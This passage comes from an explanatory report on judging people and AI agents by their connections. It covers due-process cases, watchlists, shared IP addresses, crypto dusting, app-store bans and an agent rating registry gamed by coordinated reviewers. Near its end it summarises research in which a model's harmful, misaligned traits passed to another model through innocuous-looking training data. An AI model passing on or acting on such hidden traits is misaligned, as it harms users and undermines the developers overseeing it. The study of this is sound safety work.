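The algorithm was also less likely to create a loop because it used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims mostly report themselves. An arrest in a marked area did not feed directly into the next forecast. Brantingham and colleagues write that if a system used arrests, discretionary crimes or personal information instead, "then pessimism may be warranted". A score for operators could use data that victims report or data that depends on enforcement. Cardholders dispute a charge whether or not anyone is watching the seller, much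 as burglary victims call the police, but a payment service's own audits find violations only among the sellers it chooses to check.

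## What could listed people learn and contest?

A person can dispute the records behind his score only if he knows he has a score and what went into it. In the United States, the constitutional right to due process gives people some of this information when a government, rather than a private company, takes away their liberty or property. How much information they get depends on a test from a case about disability benefits.

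### The Mathews test

In 1972, the agency that monitored George Eldridge's disability wrote to him that it thought he had recovered. The letter gave reasons and invited him to send more evidence. He disputed the reasons in writing, but the government stopped his benefits anyway. He could have had a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, but he sued to get the hearing first.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh three things:

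1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
3. what the safeguard would cost the government, including any harm to the work it is trying to do.

Eldridge lost. The Court thought that people on disability benefits were usually less desperate than people on welfare, who already had a right to a hearing before their payments stopped. It also thought doctors' reports made disability decisions fairly reliable, and that a hearing for every claimant would be expensive. Even so, Eldridge had received the reasons and a chance to answer them before he lost any money.

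Courts don't put numbers on the test, but an example with numbers can show how it works. Suppose a state licensing office flags the same 50 operators as the payment service did, 42 of them honest, and a suspension costs an honest operator $5,000. The office could first write to each operator, explain the reason and wait a week for an answer. Sending the letters and reading the replies would cost $100 per operator, or $5,000 in all. During that week, the eight fraudsters would steal another $2,000 each, or $16,000. If 30 of the honest operators cleared themselves, they would avoid $150,000 in losses, far more than the $21,000 cost of writing first. But if each fraudster could steal $20,000 in a week, writing first would cost $165,000, more than it saved. In that case, the office should suspend the operators first and hear from them soon afterwards.

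The risk of error is a bigger concern with an association score than it was with Eldridge's benefits, because Eldridge's doctors had examined him, whereas someone can get a high association score before anybody has looked at their own conduct.

### Punishing membership

If membership in a group is enough to condemn someone, a fair hearing does little for a person who really is a member. The Supreme Court confronted this problem several times during the Cold War.

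In 1947, President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees. The Attorney General drew up a list of organisations that he considered communist, fascist or otherwise subversive, and belonging to one counted against an employee. In network terms, the organisations were seeds and their members were one hop away.

The Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee, which described itself as a charity for refugees from Franco's Spain, sued along with two other groups because the Attorney General had listed them without notice or a hearing. They won 5–3 in *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath* (1951), but the five justices in the majority each wrote a separate opinion, so the case produced no single clear rule. Justice Frankfurter thought the government should hear people before condemning them to a serious loss, and the Court later quoted him in *Mathews*. Justice Douglas objected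 to guilt by association itself. Justice Jackson pointed out that the real targets were the employees, who could lose their jobs over their membership but could not challenge the organisation's listing at their own hearings, even if the organisation was a wrong seed.

Junius Scales, a Communist Party organiser in North and South Carolina, received a six-year prison sentence under a law against belonging to a group that advocated the violent overthrow of the government. In *Scales v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction 5–4 but read the law narrowly. It held that because guilt is personal, prosecutors had to prove that a member was active in the group, knew about its illegal aims and specifically intended to bring them about.

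The principle is much weaker outside criminal law. In *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), the Court let the government deport long-settled immigrants for past membership in the Communist Party, partly because it reasoned that deportation is not a punishment. Immigration officers therefore have far more freedom than prosecutors to act on someone's associations.

### Eight points

In March 2025, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, against Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison. The Office of the Attorney General's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) told officers how to identify its members. The guidance applied to Venezuelan citizens aged 14 or over who were neither citizens nor permanent residents of the United States. For each suspect, an officer had to fill in a form called the Alien Enemy Validation Guide, which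 assigned points to different kinds of evidence. These are some of the entries:

| Evidence | Category | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting membership to an officer | Self-admission | 10 |
| Phone calls with known members about the gang's business | Documents and communications | 10 |
| Messages with known members | Documents and communications | 6 |
| Tattoos that show membership or loyalty | Symbolism | 4 |
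| Doing business with the gang, for example as a service provider | Criminal conduct and information | 2 |
| Living with known members | Association | 2 |
| Appearing in group photos with two or more known members | Association | 2 |

Someone with eight points was "validated" as a member, subject to a supervisor's approval. If someone had six or seven points, the officer had to consult a supervisor and government lawyers before deciding. People with five points or fewer were supposed to go through ordinary immigration proceedings where possible.

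Suppose a man shared a flat with his brother, a known gang member, and texted him about the rent. He would have got six points for the messages and two for the shared home, which was enough to validate him although neither fact shows he had done anything for the gang. Phone calls earned points only if they were about the gang's business, but the entry for messages also covered simply communicating with known members.

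As a safeguard against this kind of weak evidence, the guide required the officer to consult a supervisor and lawyers if all of a person's points came from the symbolism and association categories, even when the total was eight or more. But messages were in another category, so the man's score would not trigger this consultation. A supervisor still had to sign the form and could ask for more information or an interview. A careful supervisor might have discovered that the texts were about rent, but the guidance did not require anyone to check.

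The form did not define a "known" member, so it could also let suspicion spread from person to person without weakening. If officers treated everyone they had validated as known, a Venezuelan friend who shared the flat and texted only the innocent brother would also score eight. So would a cousin who later shared a flat with that friend and texted him. Under the assumptions in the earlier calculation about hops, a link provides almost no evidence by the third hop, but on this form it would still be worth eight points. The government has released too little about its decisions to show whether officers used the form this way.

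No entry on the form subtracted points, so a steady job or a clean police record in Venezuela could not lower the total, though a supervisor could consider such facts. A low total did not clear anyone either. According to a footnote, a score of five or less was "not a finding" that someone was not an alien enemy, and officers could return to the case if they learned something new.

Once officers had validated someone as a member of Tren de Aragua, they were to arrest him and give him a standard notice stating the result. The notice had no space for the points or the evidence, and it stated that he was not entitled to a hearing, an appeal or judicial review.

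### The men sent to El Salvador

On 15 March 2025, the U.S. government flew 252 Venezuelan men to a high-security prison in El Salvador. It removed 137 of them solely under the Alien Enemies Act. In *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the government gave these 137 men no advance notice of the reasons for their removal and no chance to challenge it. The president's proclamation was still secret when officers loaded them onto planes. The court learned of the planned removals only because a few detainees had managed to contact their lawyers the day before.

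The Texas Tribune and ProPublica, working with two groups of Venezuelan journalists, obtained government data on 238 men from the flights. Only 32 had convictions in the United States, mostly for nonviolent offences such as shoplifting or traffic violations. Another 67 had pending charges, and 130 had neither. The journalists found foreign arrests or convictions for 20 of the 238. They found none of the 238 names on lists of about 1,400 alleged gang members kept by Venezuelan officials and Interpol.

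These figures do not prove that the men were not in the gang. A gang member may never have been caught, and no single database covers every crime in the United States, let alone abroad. The lists of alleged members may also be incomplete. A conviction for shoplifting would not have shown gang membership either. The figures also include men whom the government removed under ordinary immigration law, so they do not measure the validation guide's error rate.

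The Department of Homeland Security told the journalists that the men without criminal records were "actually terrorists, human rights abusers, gang members and more". It said it was confident in its assessments but would not provide more information to support them. The department may have been right about some of the men, but an outsider can't tell which. Hearings before the flights could have tested the evidence against each man while he was still able to call witnesses.

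### What the courts have decided

In April 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that people facing removal under the Act had to bring their cases in the districts where the government was holding them. Vladeck, in *The end of the alien enemies*, thinks this was the wrong place to send the cases, but he stresses that the ruling also required the government to notify people early and clearly enough for them to ask a court to review their detention before they were removed.

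The government then gave detainees about 24 hours' notice. In May, the Supreme Court found this inadequate but left lower courts to decide what would be enough. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's record of the litigation, *Proclamation 10903*, includes orders from judges in Colorado and Pennsylvania requiring 21 days' notice in a language the person understands.

No court has issued a binding ruling on exactly how much notice people should get, or on whether the president can use the Alien Enemies Act against a gang. In September 2025, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked the use of the Act, but two of its three judges found a revised notice procedure adequate on the evidence so far. The full court threw out that decision to rehear the case, then dismissed the appeal in August 2026. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, explained that the government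 had meanwhile removed all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law, so an order against removing them under the Act could no longer help them.

The men already removed to El Salvador won a stronger ruling, but it has helped them less in practice. They spent four months in prison there before they were sent to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange. Boasberg ruled in December 2025 that the government had denied the 137 men due process. In February 2026, he ordered it to pay for flights for those who wanted to return and contest their removal, and to let others file their cases from abroad. Those who returned would go back into custody while their cases proceeded.

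The government appealed. Associated Press' *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants* (2026) reports that two of the three judges at the hearing on 25 September seemed sceptical that the men had a right to return. The government argued that the courts had no jurisdiction because the men had not been in American custody in El Salvador. Their lawyer replied that the government had conceded it gave them no due process and should not escape the consequences by removing them quickly. The judges did not indicate when they would rule.

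As far as Vladeck knows, the government has not removed anyone under the Act since the March 2025 flights. He gives much of the credit to the Supreme Court's insistence on notice and a hearing, though lower courts had also blocked removals. The government could still use ordinary immigration law, as it did with the three men in the Fifth Circuit case, but it could no longer use the Act to bypass that law. Due process helped people who were still in the country much more than it helped the men who had to seek a hearing from abroad.

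### The No Fly List

The No Fly List bars people from boarding flights to, from or within the United States if US officials suspect they are a terrorist threat. Officials need only a reasonable suspicion to list someone. Much of the evidence is classified, so the public cannot tell how often a person's contacts are the main reason for a listing.

Until 2015, travellers turned away by an airline could complain to a government redress programme, but its reply would neither confirm nor deny that they were on the list. In *Latif v. Holder*, thirteen US citizens and permanent residents challenged this procedure. Judge Anna Brown applied the *Mathews* test in 2014 and ruled in their favour. She found that the travellers had a great deal to lose, and that the low standard of suspicion made mistakes likely when travellers could not offer evidence to defend themselves. She also found that national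 security did not justify telling them nothing. A few months later, the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list.

Under the revised procedure, US citizens and permanent residents whom an airline has turned away can find out whether they are on the list. If they are, they can ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons and reply in writing. The head of the Transportation Security Administration then makes a decision, which a federal appeals court can review. The government may still withhold some or all of the reasons if it thinks disclosing them would endanger national security.

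In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court found that the new procedure had given the remaining plaintiffs enough process, even though the government had withheld some reasons and evidence and held no live hearing. The judges accepted that mistakes were possible but gave great weight to national security. The new procedure is a real improvement on a letter that neither confirms nor denies anything, but a traveller still can't respond to a reason he isn't told, such as that he met a terrorist at a wedding, even if he was only there as the photographer.

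Even people who get off the list may not learn why they were on it. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen from Portland, Oregon, said that FBI agents questioned him in Sudan about the mosque he attended at home. He said they told him he was on the No Fly List and offered to help him get off it if he became an informant. He refused and later sued. The government removed him from the list in 2016 without explaining why it had added or removed him.

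The government then argued that the case was over because an official had declared that the government would not relist Fikre based on the information it currently had. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the declaration did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque. The ruling let him continue his lawsuit, but it did not decide whether his listing had been lawful or order the government to disclose its reasons.

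### Why a right to reply may not be enough

A listed person needs notice before the penalty, unless waiting would be too dangerous. The men on the planes did not get it, and neither did Dutch parents whose benefits stopped before officials had assessed the evidence. A traveller turned away by an airline at least learns that something is wrong, but someone who fails a secret background check may never know. Even a mistyped name can then stay in a database until an official happens to notice it.

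Notice is much less useful when the criteria or the reasons are secret. A man who knows only that officials consider him a gang member has to prove that he isn't one. If he knows that they are relying on his texts to his brother, he can show them the texts. Governments reasonably worry that disclosure could reveal informants or help criminals avoid detection. That is a good reason to hide the name of whoever reported that the man lives with his brother, but a weaker reason to hide that the shared address counted against him, since he already knows where he lives.

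Even with full disclosure, he can't rebut the link, because it is true. If the hearing only checks whether an officer added up the points correctly, he will lose. The California auditor's check of CalGang had a similar limit, since a file could support a criterion without showing that someone was in a gang. The hearing has to consider whether the man himself is a member, so that he can explain the texts and call his employer as a witness. The Supreme Court's April 2025 ruling allows this, because it lets a court decide whether someone really is an alien enemy. He may also need to challenge the evidence against his brother. Federal employees in the 1940s could not challenge the evidence against the organisations they had joined.

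Some records also count for too long. The validation guide required at least one category to involve conduct or information from the past five years, but the other evidence could be older. Texts from 2012 could provide six of the eight points if a recent group photo provided the other two. The government reviews entries on the No Fly List, but they have no fixed end date. An old link should usually count for less than a recent one, since people move, lose touch and cut ties.

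A correction may not reach every copy of a record. In 2004, an FBI agent misread the instructions on a form and mistakenly nominated Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, for the No Fly List. Police arrested her at San Francisco's airport the following January. Officials let her fly to Malaysia the next day, but the State Department revoked her visa later that month, and she could not return. She learned about the agent's mistake only when her lawsuit reached trial, almost nine years after her arrest. In 2014, Judge William Alsup ordered the government to search its watchlists and other records for traces of the mistake and to delete or correct them. An agency can comply with such an order only if it can find out who received the original record.

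## Where are software accounts and AI agents already judged by their connections?

Websites, cryptocurrency services and app stores have judged accounts by their connections for years, usually without anyone reviewing the individual case. They use shared internet addresses more casually than any other link.

### Many people behind one address

Every request to a website comes from an internet address. Many sites treat an address as though it belonged to one person, so when somebody abuses a site, the site blocks or slows all requests from that address.

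That made sense when most addresses served one household or office. But IPv4, the older addressing system that much of the internet still uses, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and organisations in North America and Europe took the largest blocks decades ago. Internet providers elsewhere often have more customers than addresses, so they put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address, an arrangement called carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT). The customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it.

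In *One IP address, many users* (2025), Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, measured the consequences. They started with more than 200,000 addresses that they had good reason to think were CGNAT, about 180,000 that belonged to virtual private networks (VPNs) and similar services, and almost 900,000 ordinary ones. They trained a program to tell the three kinds apart by their traffic. It correctly classified about 98% of addresses outside its training data, and most of its errors were VPN addresses misclassified as CGNAT.

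Traffic that looked automated made up 4.8% of requests from the median CGNAT address and 4.7% from the median address of any other kind. The averages differed more, at 7% for CGNAT and 13.1% for the rest, because some of the other addresses carried only bot traffic. Although the shared CGNAT addresses did not carry noticeably more bot traffic by either measure, websites limited the number of requests from them three times as often.

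The likely reason is that sites add together the requests from everyone who shares an address. Suppose a site allows each address 100 requests a minute. A single household is unlikely to reach that limit. But if 500 households share an address and each makes one request every two minutes, they send 250 a minute, and the site starts refusing their requests even though no household has done anything unusual. This is the same mistake as giving a large developer a worse score than a small one with the same rate of misconduct.

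Blocking the address outright would be worse, because on the median CGNAT address it would turn away about 20 human requests for every bot request.

Giotsas and Fayed found the heaviest use of CGNAT in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, and the most users per address in Africa. African users are very probably limited more often as a result, but this is an inference, because they did not publish rates of limiting by country. The limits came from rules set by Cloudflare's customers. Cloudflare's own bot detection did not treat shared addresses unfairly.

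Sharing an address is therefore enough to get someone limited. The penalty is mild compared with losing a bank account, since it often lasts only minutes and a person can try another connection. An operator may find it harder to switch. For example, the travel agency's booking agent and the reseller's agent both send their requests from the supplier's servers.

### Payments nobody asked for

In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't easily trace who paid whom. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with it. Thieves had used the service to launder stolen money, including more than $96 million from a single hack that June, according to *OFAC Sanctions Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash*, a summary by the law firm Dechert.

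Within a week, someone sent small sums through Tornado Cash to more than 600 cryptocurrency wallets. The owners included exchanges, the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal and the chief executive of Coinbase. They had not asked for the money and could not refuse it, because a blockchain payment does not need the recipient's approval. This is called "dusting".

Several recipients then could not use the website of Aave, a lending service. Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash ‘Dust Attack’* reports that one was Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain. Aave used a risk-scoring tool from TRM Labs. In a statement reproduced by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, Aave explained that the tool flagged every wallet that had interacted with Tornado Cash since the sanctions, even wallets that somebody else had dusted. Aave's website then blocked those wallets automatically.

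So a single direct link was enough to trigger a block, and a stranger could create that link cheaply. PeckShield, a blockchain security firm, put each payment at 0.1 ether, or about $190 at the time, while Blockworks put it at 0.01 ether.

Dusting also makes the link weaker evidence about everyone else. Suppose 1,000 wallets have received money from Tornado Cash since the sanctions, and 300 of them belong to money launderers. Blocking all 1,000 would have a precision of 30%. If someone then dusts the wallets of 600 strangers, precision drops to 19%, and each launderer can plausibly claim to have been dusted too.

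The correction was quick but informal. BlockTempo, a Chinese-language news site, quotes Anthony Sassano, a well-known figure in the Ethereum community, who regained access to Aave a short time later. He had not contacted Aave, only complained in public to his many followers. Someone without a large following, like the florist, would have needed an appeals process.

American recipients also faced a legal problem. The law firm Ropes & Gray explained that the sanctions technically covered dusting, so recipients had to report the money as blocked property and might need a licence to use it. But the Treasury announced that it would not prioritise enforcing late reports if dusting was a person's only connection to the sanctions, as The National Law Review noted. Unlike the Treasury, Aave's automatic check took no account of how the link had come about.

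In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because Tornado Cash's core programs run by themselves and nobody can alter them, so they are not the "property" of any foreign person. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the Treasury moved to take Tornado Cash, the seed itself, off the sanctions list before the lower court could enter judgment. In its *Notice* (2025), the U.S. Department of the Treasury told that court that it had done so on 21 March 2025. The ruling concerned the reach of a statute, not dusted wallets. Still, any service that had stored a flag against those wallets now had a record of contact with something no longer on the list, and would have to remove the flag itself.

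### When an app store closes an associate's account

App stores have good reason to look at links between accounts, because a developer whose account is closed for fraud can open another the next day. When Google closes a Play developer account for breaking its distribution agreement, it also closes "any related Google Play Developer accounts" and any new account the developer tries to open.

Google's explanation to developers does not define "related", so a link can be enough to close an account with a clean record. The developer then loses all their apps in the store, along with the apps' users, statistics and ratings. Developers can appeal each closure once, and Google will reinstate an account if it made an error.

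In January 2022, Google closed the Google Play account of Raya Games, a small company, without warning. The company's apps had been on the store for ten years and had about a million downloads. According to Android Police, a news site, the apparent cause was a former employee who had broken the store's rules. He had left the company three years earlier, and nothing still connected his account to its accounts. Google also closed the owner's personal email account. If the former employee was the seed, the company was one hop away and the owner's personal account was two hops away.

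Google rejected the company's appeal, but reviewed the case again and restored everything within hours of the owner posting about it on Reddit. As with the dusted wallets, publicity worked when no useful hearing was available. For other developers, the hardest part may be finding out which link caused the problem. A freelance game developer received a notice about "associated" accounts but could not rebut the link because nobody had identified it. He checked all of his former clients and says he found none whose account Google had closed.

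Google's *Account termination appeal time limit* introduced a 180-day deadline for appeals from 28 January 2026, on the grounds that nearly all successful appeals finish within six months. The deadline is reasonable for developers who know what allegation they have to answer, but less so if they discover a year later that Google had linked them to a stranger.

How often these closures are mistaken is hard to say. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* at least gives totals for its own store:

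| Apple developer accounts, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Closed | 193,035 |
| Closed for fraud | 192,702 |
| Appeals | 10,127 |
| Restored | 499 |

About 5% of appeals to Apple succeeded, roughly half the rate at which Anthropic overturned bans its customers appealed in early 2026. The restored accounts were 0.26% of all those Apple closed, but this doesn't measure how often Apple was wrong, because nineteen out of twenty developers did not appeal. Most of them were probably fraudsters with nothing to gain, but some may have given up or never understood the accusation. Apple also doesn't separate accounts it closed for their own conduct from those it closed because of a link, so the figures can't show whether links make mistakes more likely.

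### A public registry of agents and their ratings

AI agents now have a public rating system, and researchers have already tried to clean it up by looking at who is connected to whom. ERC-8004, launched in January 2026, is a standard for blockchain registries where anyone can register an agent and rate other people's agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and rating on the three busiest blockchains up to 13 May. *AgentValve* relied on this paper's figures on cheap reviews.

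Researchers found 173,473 registered agents, but few of them worked. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed any service. Many of the others were placeholders registered in bulk.

The ratings were weaker still. The registry stops an agent's owner from rating it but lets anyone else do so without evidence of having used it. An owner can get round the rule by opening a second account. To catch this, Xiong and colleagues traced which account first funded each reviewer. A new account needs a little cryptocurrency to pay the fee for posting a rating, so another account must send it some. If account A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put B and C in one group with A at its root. They also grouped reviewers across blockchains when one account had funded reviewers on more than one. They flagged reviewers who shared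 a root with others, then deleted those reviewers' ratings to see what remained.

| Blockchain | Reviewers | Flagged | Rated agents | Left with no ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 1,559 | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 4,310 | 77.9% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 28,592 | 86.8% |

(A second calculation in the paper gives slightly different shares of agents left with no ratings, at 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%.)

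Some of the groups behind these figures are hard to explain innocently. On Ethereum, one account had funded nine reviewers who wrote 90 ratings of the same three agents. The repetition figures imply that each reviewer rated all three agents, on average more than three times per agent. Almost 90% of the scores were a perfect 100. On BNB Smart Chain, one account had funded 20 of the 76 reviewers, and those 20 wrote nearly three-quarters of all the ratings there, including 6,295 within 24 hours.

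The clearest case was on Base, where 80 accounts each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, one straight after another, and 79 of the accounts never did anything again. The funding rule, as the researchers describe it, would have missed this group because one operator had funded all 80 accounts through a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The rule ignores smart contracts as funders because many unrelated people may use the same one. The researchers connected the accounts by tracing who had operated the contract.

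That exclusion is sensible, but the same reasoning applies to cryptocurrency exchanges. Newcomers often buy coins on an exchange and withdraw them to a new account, which makes the exchange's account the first funder of thousands of people who have never met. Exchanges commonly pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts, which the rule counts. Neither the paper's description of its method nor its appendices mention excluding exchanges.

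If a market had 1,000 honest, unconnected reviewers and 600 of them got their first coins from one of three large exchanges, the rule would flag all 600. It would wrongly classify 60% of the market's reviewers as part of a coordinated scheme. An exchange is a hub, so sharing one is about as informative about a reviewer's honesty as sharing a software supplier is about the travel agency's.

Platforms that help people set up agents could have the same effect. Xiong and colleagues found that one platform, Nookplot, had registered 6,975 agents and transferred nearly all of them to separate owners. As they warn, a platform can register agents without operating them. It might also pay its users' first fees without writing their reviews.

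The researchers did not measure a false positive rate, so nobody knows how many of the flagged reviewers were independent. When they explain the method, they appropriately treat each group as a lead by calling it a "candidate" campaign. They come closer to a verdict in the paper's opening summary, where they write that the same reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior".

Two of their results suggest caution. If the flagged reviewers were mostly selling praise, deleting their ratings should lower scores. On Ethereum, scores fell by 7 or 11 points for the typical agent that still had ratings, depending on the calculation. But scores rose by about 10 points on BNB Smart Chain and by between 0.2 and 9 on Base. Sabotage through low ratings could explain the increases. So could an automatic checking service that marks strictly and runs many accounts, which would be coordinated but not dishonest.

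The other result concerns ratings on Base that cited a payment as evidence of a real dealing. The rule flagged 713 of these 770 ratings, or 92.6%, and the same share of ratings that offered no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that citing a payment proves nothing, since the registry doesn't check the citation. But in an appendix they trace 669 of the citations to real transactions, nearly all of them payments into one escrow service, which holds a customer's money until the job is done. At least 612 of the flagged ratings must therefore have cited a real payment (669 + 713 − 770). A cheat could have been paying his own agent, and the researchers could not match the payments to the agents that received the ratings. Still, the identical rates are what one would see if the rule flagged almost everybody, honest or not.

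The paper's main conclusion, that nobody should rely on these ratings yet, doesn't depend on the flags. The registry's standard summary takes a plain average and puts almost no limit on how extreme a rating can be. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought the average to zero. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that agents normally take. The evidence that the ratings are worthless is strong, much stronger than the evidence that nine out of ten reviewers on Base are fakes.

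ERC-8004 leaves each marketplace to decide what to do with the ratings, so it doesn't block anyone itself. A marketplace that adopted the researchers' filter would discard a reviewer's ratings solely because of a funding link, and an honest agent whose only reviewers had used the same exchange would look like a newcomer. Xiong and colleagues also suggest capping the combined influence of reviewers who share a funder. This would be less severe than discarding their ratings, but all the customers of a large exchange would share one cap.

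### Risk checks in commercial agent products

The agent products that large companies have described in public depend more on identity and behaviour than on association, though links do come in.

Microsoft's Entra service, which organisations use to control who can sign in to their systems, gives agents their own identities and rates how risky they are. Most of the warning signs listed in Microsoft's documentation for the preview version, from late 2025, concern what the agent itself does, such as signing in far more often than usual or trying to open things it has no permission to use. One is based on a connection, and flags an agent that signed in on behalf of a user Microsoft already considers risky. That connection alone would get the agent blocked only if Microsoft rated the risk as high and an administrator had chosen to block high-risk agents.

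Lowering an agent's rating because the account of someone it acts for has been compromised is one of the more defensible uses of a link. If a thief steals the password of someone at the travel agency, the thief can give orders to any agent that acts for her, so the link is evidence of who may be in control. The agent's rating ought to recover once she has changed her password.

Card networks have adapted banks' "know your customer" checks, which establish who a client is, for AI agents, and some firms in the industry now speak of "Know Your Agent". Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an approved agent cryptographically signs its requests to shops. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers and verifies agents before they can pay, and uses payment credentials tied to each agent. The published designs cover verifying the agent's identity and the customer's authorisation of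 the purchase, but do not make an agent's association with a bad actor a ground for refusal.

An agent's connections could still affect how it is judged, because its purchases go through the same fraud scoring that card networks and banks already apply to other payments. And if a supplier holds one approved identity for all its clients, withdrawing that identity would stop all their purchases, much like the supplier-wide freeze that Sharif's proposal allows.

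AI companies use links most openly when they look for banned or disguised customers. OpenAI's reports on misuse describe closing whole clusters of accounts that its investigators attributed to one operation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy the abilities of its Claude models. Its evidence combined links between accounts, such as shared network addresses and payment methods, with conduct, such as near-identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Together, these make a much stronger case than a shared address alone would.

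Bystanders are still at risk. Anthropic said that one reseller network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. From outside, an ordinary customer of that network would look much like part of the scheme, because they would share its addresses and bank cards and differ only in their requests. Anthropic's published appeal figures cover bans of every kind, so they don't show how many people it banned in error because of a link.

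### Companies with the wrong owner

Ownership rules are the clearest case in which a link alone is enough, because they explicitly make it so. According to Dechert, the rule that the US Treasury applied to Tornado Cash required Americans to block the property of any entity that Tornado Cash owned, directly or indirectly, by 50% or more. The Treasury has used such a rule in its sanctions programmes since 2008. Since 2014 it has also added together the stakes of different sanctioned owners, so two sanctioned people with 25% each are enough to block a company that neither controls.

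Most association scores fade gradually with each hop, but the ownership rule passes on blocked status in full or not at all. Suppose a sanctioned man owns half of company A, A owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C. His economic share of C is 12.5%, but all three companies count as blocked because each is half-owned by a blocked person or company. If he instead held 49% of A and no other owner was under sanctions, the rule would block none of them.

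The US Commerce Department copied the idea for exports. On 29 September 2025, its Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions on companies on its main export blacklists to any foreign business in which they own a stake of at least 50%. As part of a trade truce with China, it then suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. Unless the Bureau has extended the suspension, the rule applies again. The suspension did not affect the Treasury's separate sanctions rule.

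Anthropic adopted a similar ownership rule in September 2025. It already refused to serve customers in certain countries, including China, but companies based there could still sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. It now excludes any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the subsidiary operates. Anthropic said it was concerned that such owners could be legally required to share data or cooperate with their country's intelligence services. Unlike the US government's thresholds, Anthropic's does not cover a joint venture in which such an owner holds exactly half.

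A subsidiary in Singapore can lose access under this policy without having misused anything. This is a real harm, and a clean record can't prevent it. But the purpose of a rule like this is to stop the owner from getting through a subsidiary what it can't get directly, and a majority owner usually can direct what its subsidiary does. The rule doesn't rest on a guess that the subsidiary is dishonest. The link is also visible to the company, which can look up its own shareholders, show that a supposed parent holds only 30%, or find a new investor, while the travel agency can do none of these things about the ticket reseller.

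## Would scoring AI agents by association repeat the harms?

An ownership rule is defensible because an owner can usually direct what it owns. Other links between agents are evidence of different things. When one agent misbehaves, another on the same model may have the same fault, another with the same operator may be following the same orders, and another that received its messages may have picked up harmful instructions. An agent that only shares its host may have no connection to the problem. A score that treats these links alike is likely to repeat the mistakes that police and tax officials made.

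### Same model, same faults

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. If the travel agency's booking agent misreads a fare rule, other agents on the same model may well misread it too, and their operators should hear about it. Like a product recall, such a warning concerns the product and doesn't imply that its users did anything wrong.

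Switching to a different model helps only a little. In a second comparison, of 349 models, an otherwise average pair with different developers and base architectures gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both got wrong. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture about 8, so a pair with both links was only about 1.4 times as likely to match. Some of the closest matches were also between models with no public connection that Kim and colleagues knew of. A Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, matched on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, but a registry of declared links would have treated them as unrelated.

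Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a different model family offers so little protection. Suppose two models each accept a share p of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

In one test of 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for other pairs. If each model errs 20% of the time, pairing models from different families lowers the chance that both err only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Cutting each model's error rate to 15% would lower it to 6.8%, even within one family. The measured rates of shared error were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. When the researchers read the models' verdicts in a different way, the rate was slightly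 higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

 

Models from different developers share errors on other tasks too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Some of the models in these studies are now old, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, so newer models probably share errors too.

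A reasoning fault in one model is therefore a reason to test agents built on other models too. A bug in the supplier's own code, however, is in every copy of the booking agent but probably not in rival products.

A model can also inherit traits from another model when a developer trains it on that model's output, which is a common way to make cheaper models. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then had it generate lists of numbers, removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. That copy gave harmful answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the comparison models. Traits passed reliably only between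 models with the same or a closely matched starting point.

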